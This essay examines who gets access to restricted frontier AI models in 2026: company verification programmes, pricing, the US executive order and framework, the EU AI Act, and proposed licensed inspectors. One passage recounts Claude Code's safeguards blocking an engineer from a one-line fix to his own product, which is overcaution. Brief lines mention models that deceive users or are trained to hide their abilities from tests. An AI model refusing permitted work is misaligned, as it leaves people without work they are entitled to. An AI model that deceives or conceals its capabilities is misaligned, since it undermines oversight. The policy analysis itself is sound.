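The April prices follow from Anthropic's statement in June that Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. In September Anthropic kept the base price the same but charged 75% less for reusing input the model had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic estimated in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that this would make typical work on Fable 25% cheaper. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and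 Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the November cut applied to both models.

Fable and Mythos have had the same token prices since June, so approved users pay no premium for Mythos, the unblocked version. Judging by those prices alone, Anthropic is not using price to restrict access to it.

Other costs work more like an entrance fee. The Cyber Verification Program excludes Anthropic's free plan, and customers on Pro, the cheapest paid plan, must buy credits on top of their subscription to use Mythos. Any fixed cost is also higher per person for a smaller team. If the security set-up for Red Team Access had a hypothetical fixed cost of $30,000, a team of five would pay $6,000 per person and a team of 75 would pay $400.

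The evidence can cost money too. An in-house red team has to prove that its employer runs a serious security programme. A listed company can submit the cybersecurity section of its existing annual report, while a private start-up may need an audited security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. These are reasonable signs of competence, and large companies mostly have them already.

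Companies offset some of this with grants. In August Anthropic launched the Defender Advantage Fund, which will give $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that patch open-source software, automate that work or try new kinds of protection. The fund began with a small number of large pilot grants, so at least at first, a lone maintainer benefits only if a funded organisation works on their project.

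If Anthropic spent all $35 million in Claude credits on the 4,458 reported flaws that maintainers had not patched by November, that would be about $7,850 per flaw. But maintainers need time most, and they can't use credits to pay a colleague or a mortgage. Project Glasswing's direct donations to open-source security organisations came to $4 million in cash.

Anthropic subsidizes biology research, but its subsidies don't lift any safeguards, so a drug designer could receive one and still be unable to use the model that would help most. Any researcher may apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Free seats go only to principal investigators at academic or nonprofit institutions and the members of their laboratories, which excludes small companies.

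### Choosing winners

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued in June that the two companies had become a new centre of power in the industry because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

Security firms act as though approval is worth having. A newsletter from AppSec Santa (2026) listed an announcement by IRONSCALES that it was the first email security vendor in Anthropic's programme, and a similar one by MIND for data security. The trade press covered ArmorCode's acceptance in August (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). This publicity shows that approval has marketing value, but not that the approved firms offer better security. Being first also matters less as more competitors join.

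The stronger claim holds only if firms with access can find flaws or build products that others can't match. The evidence is mixed. Public models can find many of the same vulnerabilities as restricted ones, and AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic did. The advantage access gives should be larger in work that depends on exploits, such as automated penetration testing, because public models are much weaker there.

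The product rules probably affect competition more than the list of members does. Because customers may not prompt the model, a start-up that wants to sell an AI assistant for penetration testers can't build it on Mythos. Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, and in August it added Mythos 5 to that product immediately, while its partners were still building the model into theirs. It now has to approve each outside product that might compete with its own. There are safety reasons for both decisions, and I know of no evidence that Anthropic has turned down a rival to protect its sales, but a rejected company would have good reason to wonder whether that was why.

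Competition between the AI companies limits this power. A vendor that Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI's partner programme, whose members include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, according to Axios. Most of these are large firms, which fits the worry that AI companies will pick winners. Approval also doesn't seem to resolve every objection, since Cisco Talos published its complaint about outside safeguards in the same month.

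### The companies' reply

AI companies answer that access keeps widening and that most people never needed special approval. They are right that access has widened. In April about 50 organisations had Mythos, and by October any eligible organisation or individual could apply. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites applications from organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

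The second part is accurate as a statement of policy, since Anthropic's rules let anyone do everyday work such as reviewing code and patching known issues.

The safeguards don't always match the policy. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer angrily describes asking Claude Code in November to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped him from fixing it. This looks like the everyday work that should need no approval, though a flaw that Claude has only just found may not count as a "known issue".

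Some of his other objections are weaker. He complains that applicants forfeit any exemption from data retention, but organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. He also wanted to check whether published exploits could work against his services, which Anthropic does restrict. He is right that protecting a service he already controls would require him to show identity documents and wait for an answer that might be no.

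An engineer can type a one-line fix by hand, so this block did little more than anger him. It would matter more if developers like him stopped asking about security at all. The flaws in their code would then stay in place and would not appear in any count of refusals or fallbacks.

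## Who should decide which uses are approved

The engineer who wanted to fix his own product would have had to ask permission from the company that blocked him. Most users of frontier models are still in that position. In 2026, however, the US government began to influence who got the strongest models and when. Members of Congress also proposed a role for independent inspectors.

| | AI company | US government | Independent or industry body |
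|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows best | The model, and what users ask it to do | Secret intelligence about attackers, and tests of rival companies' models | The applicant's profession |
| To whom it answers | Owners and paying customers | Congress, courts and voters | Its members, or whoever licenses it |
| What a refused applicant can do | Apply again or try a competitor | Nothing under the June 2026 order | Depends on the body's rules |
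| Main temptation | Favouring its own products and large customers | Rewarding allies and punishing critics | Protecting members from newcomers |

### Company discretion

An AI company can see better than any outsider which requests trigger its safeguards across thousands of customers. It knows much less about an applicant's work, so Anthropic publishes lists of the evidence it accepts from applicants.

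Anthropic doesn't promise to give reasons when it refuses an applicant to its cybersecurity programme. Applicants can reapply after a week, which is enough for a firm that forgot to attach a certificate but doesn't help one that Anthropic considers too close to the police. No document will change who that firm's customers are, and the firm may never learn why it was refused.

Anthropic may withdraw access for activity that violates its policies, but it also decides what counts as a violation. A testing firm that lost access halfway through a hospital contract would still owe the hospital its report.

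Some of this discretion is justified. A company that spots an attack has to close the account at once, and a full explanation would teach the attacker how to avoid detection next time. But this only justifies acting before a review and keeping detection methods secret, so a second person at the company could still check the decision a week later.

People without the usual proof, such as a registered business or a professional certificate, gain less from trying another company, because every company is likely to ask for something similar.

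### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, which sets up a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified.
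2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those trusted partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model. A power company's security team has to wait like everyone else, so the review doesn't lengthen defenders' head start unless officials use the month to find and fix flaws. The order provides for some of this work by creating a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It also tells officials to help get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which company programmes can easily miss.

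The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, so a developer can, at least formally, decline to take part. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital left off the list of trusted partners can't use the order to challenge its exclusion.

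### About 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol openly, but on 26 June, before the framework was ready, it limited the model to about 20 customers at the administration's request.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it only sent officials a list. AsiaOne reported that only customers approved by the administration would get access. In a memo to staff, quoted in a CNN story carried by KEYT, Altman said the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo suggests that officials had a veto, and it is the best evidence of the three because Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees.

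OpenAI did not name the customers at launch, so outsiders couldn't check whether the choice made sense. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding who got the newest model with "No law. No process. No oversight."

OpenAI objected that the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and partners abroad, but accepted the limit as the best route to a broad release. Less than two weeks later, on 8 July, the press reported that the administration had cleared a general launch.

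The delay was short and probably did little harm, but people worried more about the precedent. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the government would decide which companies could join future early releases. One source said Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse, would put the White House in charge of those decisions. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

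Anthropic's published rules fit neither account fully. Since October, it has reviewed applicants for its highest cybersecurity tier jointly with the US government, but its rules mention no government role in approving applicants for the two lower tiers. The government helps decide who can do the most dangerous work, while Anthropic handles the far larger number of ordinary applications. Private requests from officials, like the one OpenAI received in June, would not appear in published rules.

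### The unpublished framework

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended White House briefings.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. "State of the art" is particularly hard to apply because the best model changes every few weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably have qualified in June, but by September OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra. A developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

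During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it, and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. Testing nearly finished models should make the tests more accurate, but it leaves little time to fix a problem without delaying the launch.

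The framework excludes open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them once they are released. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that open models did not yet match the top American ones. But the gap was closing, and CNBC reported that Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

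A voluntary American process was never likely to reach Moonshot. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. This explains why the framework can't cover Chinese models, but the exemption for American models needs a separate explanation.

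The secrecy also affects competition, because a new company that hasn't read the rules can't plan a launch around them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), although an official said the government was talking to "many more" companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the document published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

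There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities. That argument doesn't apply to the procedure or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The executive order classifies only the tests and doesn't prevent the White House from publishing the rest. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

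### Licensing without a statute

Conner makes the fullest case against the arrangement in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them, all without explicit authority from Congress. Companies could in theory refuse, but they had just seen the government use export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models offline. Several other observers reach a similar conclusion, including Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

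The evidence that OpenAI acted out of fear is weaker than Conner suggests. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's shutdown. The shutdown may still have made it harder for OpenAI to refuse when officials asked it to limit the release.

Conner also describes how a president could abuse the power. An administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner offers no evidence that either of these hypothetical cases has happened, but with the criteria and lists secret, outsiders could not tell if one did.

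Some of the president's allies object for a different reason. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, thinks restricting American models will help China. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes him on the administration's earlier pro-innovation policy: "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

The government defends its role by saying that participation is voluntary and that the companies keep control. A better defence is that officials know things the companies don't. The NSA follows foreign hackers and knows which government systems are weak, so it may see a danger that a company's tests would miss. It can also compare models from rival developers, and it has no product to sell. Relying on Congress instead could be too slow, because it can take years to pass a law and a new model can arrive in weeks.

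Conner accepts part of this. He thinks the executive branch may need a power to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he wants disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. The two sides therefore disagree more about what should constrain government intervention than about whether the government should ever intervene.

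An older Institute for Law & AI memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concluded that comprehensive licensing would almost certainly require new legislation, but it named export controls among the most promising powers the government already had. It also pointed out that export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can freely download. Export controls are therefore hard to use on open-weight models.

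"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI waited for permission that it needed in practice. It is harder to say whether the word still applies in December 2026, because outsiders can't see the rules or tell which later releases went through the process.

Even a well-run government review would struggle to vet individual users. Officials could check 20 customers by hand, but OpenAI's cybersecurity programme already has thousands of members. Government also tends to be short of machine learning experts. Smith (2024) supported licensing in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* but warned that this expertise was concentrated in companies and universities. The government is much better placed to decide which capabilities are dangerous than to judge whether a nine-person testing firm is competent.

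### The EU's rules for particular uses

The European Union's AI Act regulates many AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It classes others as high-risk, including screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit, and attaches duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A company would face these duties if it used a model to rank job applicants, but not if it used the same model to tidy up meeting notes.

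The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A frontier model has no single use, so the Act treats general-purpose models separately. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act treats a model as a component and a system as a particular set-up that people can deploy for some purpose. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, however their customers use the models.

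The two sets of rules do not fit together neatly. LawAI points out that the Act defines "serious incident" only for systems, although model developers must report serious incidents too. If an approved user got Mythos to write an exploit for a power grid, but nobody had used the exploit yet, Anthropic might not know whether it had to report this.

The EU AI Act sets conditions for using AI in hiring, but it doesn't specify which penetration testers may use a model that writes exploits. European law leaves that decision to the companies running the access programmes, and most of those companies are American.

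### The case for regulating developers

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should focus mainly on large developers and less on particular models or uses. They have three main objections to regulating uses.

There are three objections to restricting AI by use. The first is that some dangers begin in training. A model that has learned to deceive people may deceive its users, who will probably not notice. The second is that lawmakers would have to predict what people will do with a general-purpose technology. The third is cost. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required many businesses to write impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because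 an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

Rules for models have a different problem because they need a technical threshold. Lawmakers often choose the amount of computing used in training, but OpenAI's small o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics even though it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base regulation on the company. They suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They compare AI developers to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The comparison suits hosted models well because the safety of giving an approved user access depends on how well the company is monitoring use at the time.

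Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections are less persuasive against restrictions on a few dual-use capabilities. Lawmakers can easily foresee that people will use working exploits to break into computers, and only those who want the capability have to apply for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that some rules on use may be justified. A regulator that followed their approach could inspect how Anthropic decides who gets Mythos, but would not make that decision itself.

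A spending threshold exempts start-ups, as intended, but it would also exempt a small company that published a dangerous open-weight model built cheaply on somebody else's work.

American states already use a similar approach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

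### Licensed inspectors

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would apply to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and impose heavier duties on those that spend more. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes independent verification organisations, which the Commerce Department would license. Each developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one.

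These inspectors could see unredacted records at any time and would assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. If they found an imminent risk of catastrophe, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. They would know far more than an ordinary outsider, and they could check a company's access programme without taking it over.

The developer would choose and presumably pay its own inspector, which gives the inspector a reason to be lenient. Company auditors have the same conflict of interest. The bill addresses this by requiring inspectors to be licensed by the government and an annual report to Congress on their independence. Having the government assign inspectors to companies would be safer still.

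The bill would also replace improvised shutdowns with a set procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, broadly a risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

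Anthropic got none of this in June. The bill's procedure would have helped OpenAI less, because the bill regulates orders and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol in response to a request.

### One credential for several companies

Outside bodies already influence who gets access. Anthropic accepts a testing firm's accreditation from CREST, an industry body for security testers, or its full membership in FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. By the time Anthropic reviews such a firm, CREST or FIRST has largely confirmed that it does security work.

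Companies could go further and accept one shared verification, so that a tester approved once could use Claude, GPT and Gemini. This would save honest applicants a lot of paperwork, but a reviewer's mistake would then affect access to all three.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 honest and 100 malicious applicants apply to three companies. Each company wrongly refuses 10% of the honest applicants and wrongly admits 5% of the malicious ones, and the companies' mistakes are unrelated.

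| Arrangement | Honest applicants refused everywhere | Malicious applicants admitted somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate reviews | 1 | 14 |
| One shared review | 100 | 5 |
| One shared review with an appeal | 50 | 10 |

Separate reviews give both honest and malicious applicants three chances to be approved, and a shared review removes the extra chances. The last row assumes that every applicant who is refused appeals, and that the appeal admits half of the honest applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. In practice, the companies' mistakes would overlap because they ask for similar evidence, so the real differences would be smaller.

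A shared credential would therefore make appeals much more important. It would also be a better target for thieves, because one stolen credential would work at every company. And an industry body run by established security firms might set requirements that new competitors can't meet.

Sharing facts about applicants would be safer than sharing decisions about whether to approve them. An outside body could confirm that a firm exists, that its testers hold their certificates and that nobody has reported it for misuse, and each company could then decide for itself. Honest applicants would still avoid most of the paperwork, and one reviewer's mistake would not shut them out everywhere. This might also cause fewer problems under competition law than a joint list of people to refuse. The LawAI memo noted that fear of antitrust enforcement had already kept AI companies from cooperating on safety.

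### What a refused user could ask for

The FRONTIER Act's protections are for developers. According to the summary, the developer can request a hearing on an emergency order, but no equivalent is mentioned for customers who lose a tool they depend on. Courts may not help customers either. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, expects courts to settle the disputes that began in June, but asked who outside the AI companies would have standing to sue, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

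AI companies could give users some of the same protections without waiting for a law. They could give refused applicants a short reason, such as "we could not confirm your certificates", from which an attacker would learn almost nothing. Someone other than the first reviewer could decide the appeal by a fixed date. An urgent suspension could lapse after a few weeks unless the company confirmed it.

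Firms that lose access during a client's project need the fastest answers. Anthropic already aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, so a similar target for urgent appeals seems achievable, at least for simple cases.

Companies could also publish how many people they refuse and how many of those refusals they reverse on appeal. A high reversal rate would show that the first reviews were careless. A rate near zero could mean either that the reviews were accurate or that the appeals were a formality, and an independent inspector would have to read a sample of the files to find out which.
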